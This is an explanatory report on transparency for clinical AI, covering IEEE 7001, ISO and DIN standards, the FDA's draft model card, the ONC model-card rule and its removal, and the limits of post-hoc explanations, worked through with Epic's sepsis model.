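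Choosing a transparency level for a hazard still takes judgement, since neither standard has a formula for converting the severity of a harm into a level. Two competent teams could assess the same bear and ask for different levels. The written reasons at least let others see where the teams differ.

### A specification for the sepsis alert

The same method works for a product already in hospitals, such as the second version of Epic's sepsis model. An ethical risk assessment of it would include at least these hazards:

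1. A nurse takes the absence of an alert in the first hour as a good sign, although the model has no reliable score until a complete blood count is back.
2. Staff stop responding to alerts because most are false.
3. A hospital chooses its alert threshold using an accuracy figure based on other patients or another definition of sepsis.
4. A patient dies after a missed case, and nobody can establish the score, the data behind it or the version in use.
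5. Patients don't know that software is scoring their records.

Evidence of what hospital staff and patients want can help set the levels. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) asked staff and patients at Geneva University Hospitals to rate possible transparency measures. Human review of the decision ranked highest, with 84% calling it essential. The figure was 68% each for an explanation of the determining factors, the model's confidence level and documentation of the training data, and 60% for being told that AI is in use. Participants also rated how much transparency they wanted in five scenarios, on a scale from 1 to 10, and the averages for confidence and determining factors were both above 8.5. These preferences do not show that an explanation would improve care, but they are a reason to ask for more than a manual.

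| Group | Levels | Reason | Evidence an assessor would ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users: nurses and doctors | 1, 2 and 3 | Staff may misread silence or start to ignore alerts | A ward guide giving the first-hour gap and the local rate of false alerts; practice cases; a display of the main inputs behind each alert, or the words "no reliable score yet" |
| Public: patients and families | 1 and 2 | Patients cannot see that software is involved | A notice at admission that explains what the software does and which data it uses |
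| Certifiers: the notified body and the hospital's safety committee | 3, plus details of the training data | Performance varies with the patients, the threshold and the definition of sepsis | A validation report that states its definition; a copy of the model to run on local test records; the make-up of the training data |
| Investigators: reviewers of missed cases | 4 | A score is hard to interpret later without its inputs, threshold and version | A past score recalculated from the log, and a record of the reasons that staff saw |
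| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 4 | The provider and the hospital both influence how the model behaves | Quality certificate, ethical risk assessment and governance procedure; a dated record of who set the threshold and approved each refit |

The specification stops at level 3 for users because a "what if" function could mislead them. The model predicts sepsis from patterns in past records and does not calculate what a treatment would do. The first version counted antibiotic orders towards the score, so a doctor who used the function to see what would happen without antibiotics would have seen the score fall, and might have concluded that the patient would be safer without them. Level 5 would continuously explain a score that the software recalculates up to 96 times a day, to staff who already receive too many alerts.

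The specification does not require disclosure of source code to certifiers. A hospital's safety committee would learn a great deal about how often the model misses sepsis by running it on 10,000 past local cases, and very little by reading hundreds of decision trees. Epic also has a commercial interest in keeping the code private.

Level 4 for investigators means storing the reasons as well as the scores. At level 3, an engineer could use the exact inputs and model version to recalculate a score months later, but this would not show a reviewer the reasons the nurse saw. Those reasons come from a separate explanation method, which may not match what the model computed. The visualisation tools of level 5 would add little, since the log for one patient is a short timeline. From level 3 upwards the log should follow an open or industry standard, and until ISO/IEC 24970 is available, a provider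 would have to name another one.

The public's levels were the hardest to set. The category of "public" fits a pedestrian near a driverless car better than a patient, who never interacts with the alert but whose treatment may depend on it. The specification requires no more than level 2 because patients do not act on the score and can ask their doctors questions. A family that wants to know why staff missed a case would depend on the hospital's willingness to share what the investigators' log shows. A healthcare version of the standard could make patients a sixth group.

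Some of the evidence has to come from the hospital, because Epic cannot state the local rate of false alerts or record who changed the threshold. In a related argument about AI governance in general, *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) warns that treating transparency as a property of an AI system in isolation produces token disclosures with no particular purpose. It asks what has to be in place before anyone can answer a question that involves more than one organisation. A specification for the sepsis alert would therefore need another column naming who supplies each item.

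### What two newer documents add

IEEE 7001 grades the information that each group receives but does not give providers a detailed list of things they could disclose. ISO/IEC 12792:2025, the taxonomy that CEN-CENELEC adopted as a European standard, fills that gap. It arranges items of information under four headings, and the sepsis model shows what might go under each:

- Context covers effects on society, workers, consumers and the environment. For the sepsis model, this could include the extra work that false alerts create for nurses.
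- System covers intended and precluded uses, functional limitations, logging, configuration and performance in operation. The missing score in the first hour is a functional limitation, and each hospital's threshold is part of the configuration.
- Model covers the type of technology, the features it takes from the input data and how its developers built it. Here a provider would say that the model uses gradient-boosted trees, and whether antibiotic orders are still an input.
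- Dataset covers where the data came from, what it contains, how people prepared it, and its biases and limits. The definition of sepsis that the developers used to label past cases belongs here.

The taxonomy gives providers, hospitals and regulators a shared vocabulary. It has separate entries for validation processes, measurements during operation and comparison with alternative systems, any of which a provider might otherwise leave out of the "validation report" that the sepsis specification calls for. It also allows for differences in what each group needs and for limits on what a provider can disclose. But it has no levels or pass mark, so a company could use its terms correctly and still disclose very little. ISO charges 181 Swiss francs for the taxonomy, while IEEE 7001 is free.

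The German document, DIN SPEC 91528, starts from a particular application. In the project's business plan, DIN (2024) explained that the document was needed because the EU's AI Act, the OECD and others differed on what providers should disclose and had no common terminology, which made transparency duties hard to apply. A consortium that included research institutes, testing companies and Deutsche Bank published the 78-page document in August 2026, and it is also free. The consortium used a quick procedure in which members planned to vote by simple majority and not to publish a draft for public comment, so the document has had less outside scrutiny than a full standard would.

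DIN's *Application-Oriented Transparency Requirements for AI Systems* (2026) is built around eight guiding questions. A hospital could apply them to the first-hour gap in the sepsis score like this:

| Guiding question | Answer for the first-hour gap |
|---|---|
| What content? | The model has no reliable score until the blood count is back |
| Why? | So that staff do not take silence as reassurance |
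| Which impact? | Late treatment of a patient with sepsis |
| Who from? | Epic informs the hospital, and the hospital informs its wards |
| Who to? | The nurse and doctor looking after the patient |
| How? | A message in place of the score, and a practice case in training |
| When in the lifecycle? | Before a hospital adopts the model, and during use |
| Which context? | Emergency departments and wards that admit new patients |

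An IEEE 7001 specification has no obvious place for the answers about who supplies the information, when, and in what setting. An assessor could award level 1 for users if the gap were described on page 40 of a manual, but someone who had answered the eight questions would know that the nurse needs the message on the bedside screen.

The German document also works through the items in Article 13 of the AI Act, which covers instructions for deployers, and gives examples of a skin-diagnosis app, a system that recommends supply decisions, and robots that assemble products alongside people. IEEE 7001 predates the Act and has nothing comparable. DIN's method lacks a common scale, so two companies that answer the same eight questions will each have their own tailored requirements, and a buyer cannot easily tell which is more open.

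The three documents complement each other reasonably well. A provider could use the IEEE levels to decide how much transparency each group needs, the ISO taxonomy to check that nothing is missing, and the German questions to decide who delivers each item and how.

### Weaknesses in the grading, and the drafters' replies

A system complies with IEEE 7001 if it reaches level 1 for just one group. Epic could give nurses a manual, offer nothing to patients, certifiers or investigators, and still call the sepsis model compliant. Winfield and colleagues accept that such a bare claim would be misleading. They say that compliance should be reported with the full assessment for each group, and that a low level may be enough for a harmless product. This is a fair answer for readers who see the full assessment, but it is less help to a hospital manager who sees only the word "compliant" in a brochure,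 so buyers would be wise to ask for all five results.

A more serious weakness is that the assessor checks whether a feature exists and need not check whether it helps anyone. The standard's definition of transparency does require information to be honest and meaningful to its recipient, but a "why" function can earn level 3 even if nurses misunderstand every answer it gives. Winfield and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which explanation tools made data scientists over-confident in a model, so adding a feature could raise the transparency level and make over-reliance worse. Leue and colleagues suggest a partial remedy of making an explanation's correctness part of the definition of explainability.

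*The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (2025) instead defines its four levels of transparency mainly by what users come to understand. At level 2 they have a coarse idea of how the system produces results, at level 3 an approximate but faithful one, and at level 4 an accurate one, which the developer can show only by testing end users. Such tests take time and money, and their results may not carry over from one hospital's staff to another's. Checking whether a feature is present is quicker and cheaper, and two assessors are likely to agree. A hospital could combine feature checks with user testing by adding a test to the evidence for the sepsis alert. It might require that nine out of ten nurses, after training, correctly say what it means if there is no alert while the blood count is still pending.

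Some levels also required more than existing technology could do. Schor and colleagues quote the August 2021 draft as saying that all levels were "technically feasible", but Winfield and colleagues wrote that levels 3 and 4 for users went beyond the state of the art in robotics and that the methods were only emerging. The higher levels for certifiers require verifying systems that learn, which was also still a research problem. The drafters reply that they meant to challenge designers, and that an assessment is especially valuable when it exposes gaps in a machine-learning system.

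That reply works better for assessments than for specifications. A buyer learns something true from an honest assessment that gives a neural network level 1 for users, but a specification that demands level 4 from the same network pressures the supplier to provide answers whether or not they are accurate. Language models can now produce a fluent answer to almost any "why" or "what if" question, so suppliers can easily meet the literal wording of these levels, but it is harder to establish that the answer matches what the system computed.

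The standard also contains no advice on how to build the features it grades. Winfield and colleagues concede this, but argue that its two processes are a strength because they are clearly set out. They also report that the drafters discussed whether a system should interpret its own records. Interpretation may introduce errors, but readers may not understand a raw log. The separate scales reduce the problem because investigators can get the log and users the explanation, but the explanation may still be inaccurate.

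### Use since 2022

There is little public evidence that companies use IEEE 7001 on real products. The entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, OECD's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*, lists no examples of use, although users can submit them. Companies do not have to report their use there, and some may use the standard privately. IEEE SA also runs a certification programme, CertifAIEd, whose criteria include transparency. IEEE SA describes IEEE 7001 as a complement to the programme.

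Researchers have used the standard more visibly. Schor and colleagues surveyed and interviewed designers in late 2021, shortly before it was published. The designers considered transparency important and difficult, and welcomed help with it, but many did not find the standard's recommendations for users particularly appropriate. This is a poor sign for a document written partly for designers, although they judged only the user levels and had not tried to apply them to a product.

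Heinisch, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2024) used IEEE 7001 in an experiment reported in *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots*. The 146 participants shopped in a mock hardware store with a humanlike robot as the sales assistant, and the researchers measured emotional reactions. For one group of 21, they put up explanatory signs based on the standard, which shows that engineers can turn part of it into something physical. A hidden operator chose the robot's words throughout, so the study did not assess an autonomous product.

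Auditors and other standards writers mostly cite IEEE 7001 in passing. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification of risks for AI audits, links the standard to the general category of transparency and explainability but doesn't use its individual levels. In a 2024 business plan, DIN listed IEEE 7001 as related work but concluded that no existing standard covered the subject of the German project.

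The ethical risk assessment that is supposed to set the levels has had at least one practical trial. In *Ethical assessment of a hospital disinfection robot*, McGinn, Scott and colleagues combined the BS 8611 method with an "ethics canvas", a worksheet for thinking through a technology's effects on people.

The drafters hoped that groups in vehicles, healthcare and other fields would write their own versions, numbered 7001.1, 7001.2 and so on, with more exact requirements. IEEE's page for the standard lists no active projects for the working group that wrote it. Another group could write these versions, and IEEE will in any case need to revise the standard within ten years of approving it to keep it active. Meanwhile, the Geneva team produced a catalogue of 20 transparency indicators for clinical AI and matched them to five outside frameworks, which include the AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001 but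 not IEEE 7001.

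## Writing the instructions, labels and model cards

Providers of medical AI describe it mainly in the device's label and instructions for use. Some also add a model card, a short structured summary of a model's purpose, data, performance and limits. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed this format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). Article 13 of the EU's AI Act calls for similar information in the instructions for use, but American regulators have described the contents in more detail.

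### Why a label has to name the population

Most labels give two measures of accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the software correctly leaves alone. A doctor looking at an alert wants a different number, the chance that the alert is right. This is the positive predictive value (PPV), and it depends on prevalence, meaning how common the condition is among the patients:

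PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose a product has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and two clinics each use it on 1,000 patients.

| | Clinic where 20% have the condition | Clinic where 2% have it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 160 | 16 |
| Missed cases | 40 | 4 |
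| False alerts | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 67% | 14% |

The software is identical in both clinics. A specialist heart clinic might resemble the first and a family doctor's practice the second. If the label gave only the 67%, the family doctor would trust the alerts far too much, even though the maker had measured that figure honestly. The label has to describe the patients in the test and state how many of them had the condition. Printing the PPV for several prevalences would also help, because each clinic could then find the prevalence closest to its own.

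The formula can't replace a local test, because sensitivity and specificity can also change from place to place. For example, hospital patients are often sicker than those at a family practice, and severe cases may be easier for a model to detect than mild ones.

### The FDA's example model card

The FDA's draft guidance for makers of AI-enabled medical devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), includes an outline of a model card and a completed example. The FDA published it on 7 January 2025. Chen's *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (2026) still described it as a draft in May 2026, and no final version has been found since. A separate final guidance document, which the FDA issued in August 2025, covers plans for updating a model after the FDA has authorised it (National Law Review, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, 2025).

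Even a final version would only make recommendations. The draft explains that the FDA does not require a model card or any particular format, and that makers should not treat the example as a template. The outline has these main headings:

- Device information: the name, version, date and type of model.
- Description: the intended users and patients, the setting, the inputs and outputs, and how far the software automates a decision.
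- Performance and limitations: accuracy with confidence intervals, known biases and failure modes, the data used in testing, and patient groups that were scarce in the data.
- Risk management: possible harms, how the maker updates and monitors the model, and how a hospital can test it on its own patients.
- Development: the source, type and quality of the training data.

The FDA used research with users to design the layout for readers without technical training. It suggests letting people expand digital cards one section at a time. Unlike the IEEE's transparency levels, the draft also recommends providing evidence that users can understand the important information and apply it in clinical decisions.

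The completed example is for a fictional product that looks for "Disease X" in a ten-second electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. It appears in the kind of public summary that makers write when they seek clearance for a device by comparing it with one already on the market. The fictional maker tested its software on 25,000 patients in five health systems and found a sensitivity of 84%, a specificity of 83% and a PPV of 55%. The summary then explains these results in plain language, in a passage every maker could usefully copy. Among 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have the disease, the software would correctly flag about 168 and wrongly flag about 136.

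The card itself leaves out several things that a hospital would want to know, some of which appear elsewhere in the summary.

| Missing or unclear on the card | Why a hospital would want it |
|---|---|
| The share of test patients who had the disease | The card gives a PPV of 55.3%, which applies only where about 20% of patients have it |
| The definition of Disease X, a heart wall at least 15 mm thick | A hospital that uses another cut-off cannot compare results |
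| Whether the product suits patients with pacemakers | The test excluded them, but the intended use does not |
| Results by race, age, hospital and ECG machine | The summary has them, but someone who receives only the card would not see them |
| Computing needs and software quality | The headings are there with nothing filled in |

The choice of test patients raises a larger problem. Everyone in the test had an ultrasound scan of the heart within 30 days of the ECG, presumably because a doctor had a reason to order one. Yet the card presents the product as a way to screen people where heart imaging may not be available, and the disease would probably be less common among them. If only 2% of them had it, about 9% of positive results would be right. The maker's target for this share, the PPV, was at least 50%. Even if 10% of patients had the disease, the PPV would be 35%.

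Subgroup results also need sample sizes. The summary gives a sensitivity of 83.6% for Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander patients, who made up 0.3% of test participants. Only about 75 people were in this group and perhaps 15 had the disease, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 95%. The FDA left the confidence intervals blank because the data are invented, and tells real makers to supply them. The card warns that only 10% of participants were under 40, but a result from those 2,500 people is much more reliable than one from 75.

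Readers should also check which test a figure comes from. The table comparing the product with its older rival lists a sensitivity of 87%, which the maker calculated from data it had set aside during development. The test at five health systems gave 84%, and a buyer comparing products should use that figure.

The entries on monitoring are the card's best part because they specify what will happen and when, which a promise of "ongoing monitoring" would not. Before full use, a hospital runs the software for a month to find problems and measure performance on some of its own patients, or supplies past records for the same purpose. The product then recalculates its performance every six months and emails the hospital and the maker if the result falls outside the expected range. All hospitals can read anonymised reports of successes and failures elsewhere.

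### Devices that generate text

The Disease X product has only three outputs: disease present, disease unlikely, or an error message. Anyone can count how often each one is right. This is much harder for a device built on generative AI, which might write a free-text summary of a patient's record.

On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on such devices and asked for comments on risk assessment, testing before sale and monitoring afterwards. In its announcement, the FDA acknowledged that these devices may pose risks that other AI devices do not. The paper precedes even draft guidance, so it does not yet specify what makers should disclose.

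The usual headings of a model card would still apply, but the maker would have to fill them in differently. A summary in which every sentence is correct can still be dangerous if it omits a penicillin allergy, so in the performance entry the maker would need to define a serious error, count omissions separately, and state who judged the outputs and how many they read. In the version entry, the maker would have to name the underlying language model as well as the product, since an outside supplier may update that model on its own schedule.

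### How Epic's sepsis model performed at Michigan

Epic's first sepsis model shows what can happen when hospitals have an accuracy figure without this kind of detail. Hundreds of hospitals were already using the model when Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). External validation means testing a model on patients whose data were not used to develop it.

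The Michigan team examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients, of which about 7% involved sepsis. They used an alert threshold of 6, which was within the range that Epic recommended. At that setting:

- the model flagged 18% of all stays;
- 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis;
- it caught 33% of the sepsis cases;
- it correctly left alone 83% of the stays without sepsis.

A hospital that knew the last two figures and its own sepsis rate could have calculated the 12% before switching on the alerts. The team also examined how often the model would have helped. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not promptly treated with antibiotics, or 7% of all patients with sepsis.

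The model ranked patients much less accurately at Michigan than in Epic's own tests. The differing definitions of sepsis are a more likely cause than prevalence, because ranking accuracy does not depend on how common sepsis is. A useful model card would have given Epic's definition next to its accuracy figure and listed antibiotic orders among the inputs.

The study covered one academic health system, so it could not show that the model did equally badly everywhere. It still led Epic to overhaul the model in 2022. The California Department of Justice (2026) cited both the study and the overhaul to argue for disclosure when it opposed removing a federal rule on model cards.

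### The rule on 31 source attributes

That rule applied to electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies the software used for these records. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programmes. According to the National Law Review, more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products.

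In January 2024, ONC published the HTI-1 rule, which gave developers until 31 December 2024 to provide 31 "source attributes" for the predictive tools in their certified records. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some, including who developed and funded the tool, its output, its intended use, the uses it was not meant for, and descriptions of the training and test data. Others covered known risks, validation, performance and maintenance. Developers also had to manage these tools' risks.

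The rule had two limits, which can be seen in its text as reproduced in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025). Record developers had to supply complete, plain-language descriptions only for tools they provided themselves, so a hospital that bought a sepsis model from another company could not count on getting them. For some attributes, including external validation, a developer could also indicate that the information was not available. A developer could therefore comply without any outside test of its model, although a hospital committee would see the gap and could ask about it.

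In December 2025, ONC proposed removing the model card requirement as part of a wider rule called HTI-5, which would have deleted 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revised seven. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the final rule, released on 26 October 2026, deleted 14 and revised seven. The model card requirement was still removed. It ends on 28 December 2026, the effective date given in GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, as does the duty to manage risks.

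### The government's reasons and the objections

ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), opens by presenting the changes as a way to reduce the burden on developers. It argues that cheaper certification will bring more companies into the market and give hospitals more choice, and cites two of the administration's executive orders on deregulation. The health department expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion, only part of which comes from the model cards.

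For the model cards in particular, the proposal gave four reasons, which California's letter sets out:

1. Most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the information, and ONC knew of no public evidence that anyone had opened it.
2. The savings and benefits that ONC had expected from transparency had not appeared.
3. Other technology companies in healthcare did not have to provide the cards, so oversight was uneven.
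4. Removing the requirement would reduce costs and encourage innovation.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that the final rule kept the points about clinicians and cost. ONC also argued that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. A large majority of public comments had opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the cards were mainly for the staff who choose, buy and oversee software, not for doctors at the bedside.

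In a February 2026 letter, California's attorney general objected to abolishing the model cards, drawing on an inquiry into hospitals' use of algorithms that his office had begun in 2022. Many hospitals told the office that they relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally knew little about how the vendor had built the model, and reported that vendors often treated important information as proprietary. Some had removed race from the data but had not checked whether this affected bias. He argued that if hospitals find the cards hard to use, the government should improve them.

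One of the letter's examples is a widely used algorithm for choosing patients for extra care. In 2019, researchers reported in *Science* that it was much less likely to select Black patients. Its developers had used healthcare costs as a measure of medical need, but Black patients, who had less access to care, tended to cost less at the same level of illness. A single line on the model card giving the output as "predicted cost" would have let a hospital question that choice before using the scores.

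ONC's evidence on clinicians is weak. Its proposal came less than a year after developers had to comply, and a lack of published evidence doesn't show that nobody read the cards. Even if nurses never opened them, a purchasing committee that read a card once could have protected every patient on the ward. California's evidence that people want the cards isn't strong either. The state cites a Coalition for Health AI survey in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents called AI transparency important. The respondents belonged to an organisation that has developed its own model cards, and calling transparency important doesn't show that they would use a card to reject a product.

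The complaint about uneven oversight is stronger, since HTI-1 required more of a record developer than of a rival selling a similar tool separately. ONC made the treatment more equal by dropping the requirement, though it could instead have asked for the same information about every predictive tool in a certified record.

Many tools built into health records fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. For those tools, the discrimination rule is now the main federal safeguard, according to Nonalgorithmic. The rule could help with an algorithm that disadvantages Black patients, but it would do little about a sepsis model that misses two thirds of cases in every group.

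The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of electronic health record systems, was more positive. It said it was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations, but it was still evaluating the final rule and did not single out the model cards.

### What makers disclose

With the federal requirement ending, more depends on what companies publish without it. Two audits suggest that they publish little.

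In *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024), Fehr, Citro and colleagues examined 14 AI products for radiology that carried the CE mark, which a device needs for sale in the EU. They searched the makers' websites, scientific papers and the EU's device database for answers to 55 questions about development, validation, ethics and the limits of use. They gave 1 point for full information, half a point for partial information and none for missing information. The products scored between 6.4% and 60.9% of the possible points, with a median of 29.1%. Information about training data was often missing, as were warnings about using the product in other settings or on other groups of patients.

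*Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025), published in *npj Digital Medicine*, scored the public summaries of 1,012 devices on 17 items describing the data, the model and its performance. The average score was 3.3 out of 17. Nearly half of the summaries reported no clinical study, and more than half gave no measure of performance. Scores rose by only 0.88 points after the FDA and its partners published principles for good machine-learning practice in 2021.

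Both audits scored only public documents. A low score means that an outside researcher, a patient or a hospital still choosing between products would struggle to find the information. The maker may still have done the work and given much more information to the FDA, a European notified body or a paying hospital. The scores also give unlike items equal weight, so a company could gain as much by naming its type of neural network as by admitting that nobody had tested the product on children. Neither audit could establish whether the information in the documents was true.

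The two results are consistent with what hospitals told California, although the audits covered regulated devices and the inquiry covered a wider range of software. The FDA's draft may improve the summaries of new devices, but it is also voluntary, and the small change after 2021 suggests that encouragement has a limited effect.

### Putting disclosure into the contract

American hospitals can still get this information by making it a condition of purchase. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 attributes into the contract and asking for them again with every update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and may have nobody who can judge the answers. Small hospitals would therefore gain most from standard terms that many hospitals used together.

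The wording of the contract matters, because a vendor can fill in every heading and still say very little. For a sepsis alert, a hospital could ask for answers of this kind:

| Item | An answer of little use | An answer a hospital can act on |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | "Supports clinical decisions" | Prompts a nurse to assess an adult inpatient for sepsis; not for children or for ruling sepsis out |
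| Population | "Validated on diverse patients" | The number of stays, hospitals and dates, and the share with sepsis |
| Definition | "Sepsis" | The exact criteria, and the time at which the developers counted sepsis as beginning |
| Performance | "Up to 83% accurate" | Sensitivity, specificity and the share of alerts that are right, at a stated threshold |
| Subgroups | "No bias found" | Results by age, sex, race and type of ward, with numbers of cases and confidence intervals |
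| Known failures | "Use clinical judgement" | No reliable score until the blood count is back |
| Updates | "Regularly improved" | The version number, what changed, and new test results before the hospital switches |
| Monitoring | "Continuously monitored" | Who checks which figure, how often, and the result at which they turn the alert off |

Hospital staff have to count the alerts, the missed cases and the times they overruled the software to learn how a tool performs on their own wards, because a contract cannot establish this. A Medicare pilot that uses AI to review requests for treatment shows the value of such records. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and approval rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, so the clinicians reversed more than half of the software's decisions not to approve. The public learned this only because the government had kept the figures and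 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained them through a lawsuit.

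## Explaining single decisions and checking that the explanations are true

A model card describes how a system performs across many patients, but a nurse looking at one alert may also want to know why this patient's score is high. To make that possible, developers can build an interpretable model, whose whole calculation a person can follow, or they can build a complex model and use a separate method to produce a post-hoc explanation of each result. If they use post-hoc explanations, somebody also has to check that these are faithful, meaning that they match what the model computed.

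### Interpretable models or explanations added afterwards

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for interpretable models wherever a decision can seriously harm someone. Rudin notes that many post-hoc explanations are simpler models that imitate the original. If the imitation were perfect, a hospital could use the simple model and discard the complex one, so the two must differ somewhere. An imitation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong about it in the other 10%, and the reader cannot tell which cases those are.

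A model that imitates another can also reach the same result in a different way. COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin argues that COMPAS may not have depended on race directly, because criminal history and age are correlated with race in the data. The journalists' model could have matched many of the scores without showing how COMPAS produced them.

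Complexity brings mistakes of its own. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each person. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. Rudin compares it with a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences, which was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. A program called CORELS found the list by looking for the one that minimises this sum:

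share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ set at 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it cuts errors by at least one percentage point, which keeps the list short. The search is computationally hard, and Rudin accepts that interpretable models can take more expert time to build.

Rudin rejects the usual objection that simple models are less accurate, calling it a myth for tables of meaningful measurements. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The team gained more from reading the models, which helped them correct the data and abandon false assumptions about the data.

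The sepsis model is a less clear case. Epic's readable first version predicted worse than the boosted trees that replaced it, but Epic changed other things at the same time. It would help here to adopt Rudin's proposal that anyone who introduces a black-box model must report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A stricter proposal would bar a black box from high-stakes use if an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

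Images are harder because a single pixel has no meaning that a rule could use. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic and colleagues) suggests that developers of medical devices often choose black-box models because they expect them to do better on images and genetic data. Recent work has narrowed this performance gap for chest X-rays. *MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) cuts each X-ray into 64 squares and has a neural network score each one separately. The final result depends only on the average of the 64 scores, so a doctor can see exactly how much each square contributed. The team trained this model and an ordinary version of the same network on 223,414 X-rays.

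| Measure | Squares scored separately | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy, 10 findings | 90.7% | 90.8% |
| Ranking accuracy, all 14 findings | 90.2% | 91.1% |
| Sensitivity, all 14 findings | 76.3% | 79.8% |
| Specificity, all 14 findings | 85.1% | 84.4% |

The design loses little accuracy, though a hospital might care about the 3.5-point drop in sensitivity. The loss was clearest for pneumonia. The design also can't combine evidence from distant parts of an image, as a radiologist does when an enlarged heart and shadows in both lungs together suggest congestion. It is only partly interpretable, because it shows which square raised the score but not how the network scored that square. Of two other interpretable designs that the team trained on the same X-rays, one performed close to chance and the other made meaningful predictions for only a few of the findings.

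The evidence therefore supports trying an interpretable model first, particularly for laboratory results and vital signs. For images, a developer may have to accept either somewhat lower accuracy or an explanation that covers only part of the calculation.

### How heat maps are made

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affected a network's result. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the network's score would change if one pixel changed slightly. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) writes the gradient as ∂S/∂x, where S is the score and x is the input.

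The gradient can miss pixels that matter. Once a network is confident, a small change to an important pixel may barely move the score. A method called integrated gradients deals with this by starting from a baseline image x̄, often a blank one, fading in the real image, and adding up the gradients on the way:

(x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

Medical researchers often use a third method, Grad-CAM. It works in five steps:

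1. Run the X-ray through the network and take the score for one finding, such as fluid around the lung.
2. Take the grids of numbers in the network's last convolutional layer. Each grid records where in the image the network responded to some pattern.
3. Calculate how strongly the score depends on each grid, and average this into one weight per grid.
4. Multiply each grid by its weight, add them together, and set negative values to zero.
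5. Stretch the result to the size of the X-ray and lay it over the image in colour.

The map shows a location but not how the network used what was there. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a dog produced almost the same map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". A developer who shows only the map for the correct answer would hide this problem.

### How Shapley values divide up a score

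Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. In medicine, they divide a patient's score among the model's inputs. Suppose a simplified sepsis model uses only two signs, high lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen) and a fast heart rate. It gives a patient with neither sign a risk of 10%. High lactate alone raises this to 20%, a fast heart rate alone to 14%, and the two together to 34%.

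The contribution of each sign depends on which one enters the calculation first, so the method tries both orders and takes the average.

| Order | Added by lactate | Added by heart rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 20 − 10 = 10 | 34 − 20 = 14 |
| Heart rate first | 34 − 14 = 20 | 14 − 10 = 4 |
| Average | 15 | 9 |

Lactate gets 15 points and heart rate gets 9, which add up to the full rise of 24. For a model with n inputs, the general formula for input j is:

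φⱼ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

S is any set of the other inputs, v(S) is the model's result when it has only those inputs, and the first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly that set comes before j. Twenty inputs have more than a million combinations, so the software, usually a package called SHAP, relies on estimates and shortcuts. The common version of SHAP starts from the average prediction, not from a single "patient with neither sign", and replaces missing inputs with values from other patients. This can create combinations of values that no real patient could have, and the model's results for them still affect the answer.

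The 15 and the 9 do not show how far the estimate would fall if one sign were normal, or whether the two signs interact. If this patient's lactate were normal, the model's estimate would fall from 34% to 14%, a drop of 20 points rather than 15. This is because 10 of the 24 points appear only when both signs are present, and the method splits those 10 equally. A different model might give 25% for lactate alone, 19% for heart rate alone and 34% for both. It would produce the same 15 and 9, although its two signs do not interact.

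Neither number is evidence of cause. High lactate is usually a sign that a patient is seriously ill, and lowering it without treating the infection would not reduce the patient's real risk by 15 points. Epic's first model used antibiotic orders as an input, so a Shapley value could have shown antibiotics "adding" to a patient's risk of sepsis. *To explain or not to explain?*, a review of explanations in clinical software, warns that clinicians may mistake such correlations for causes.

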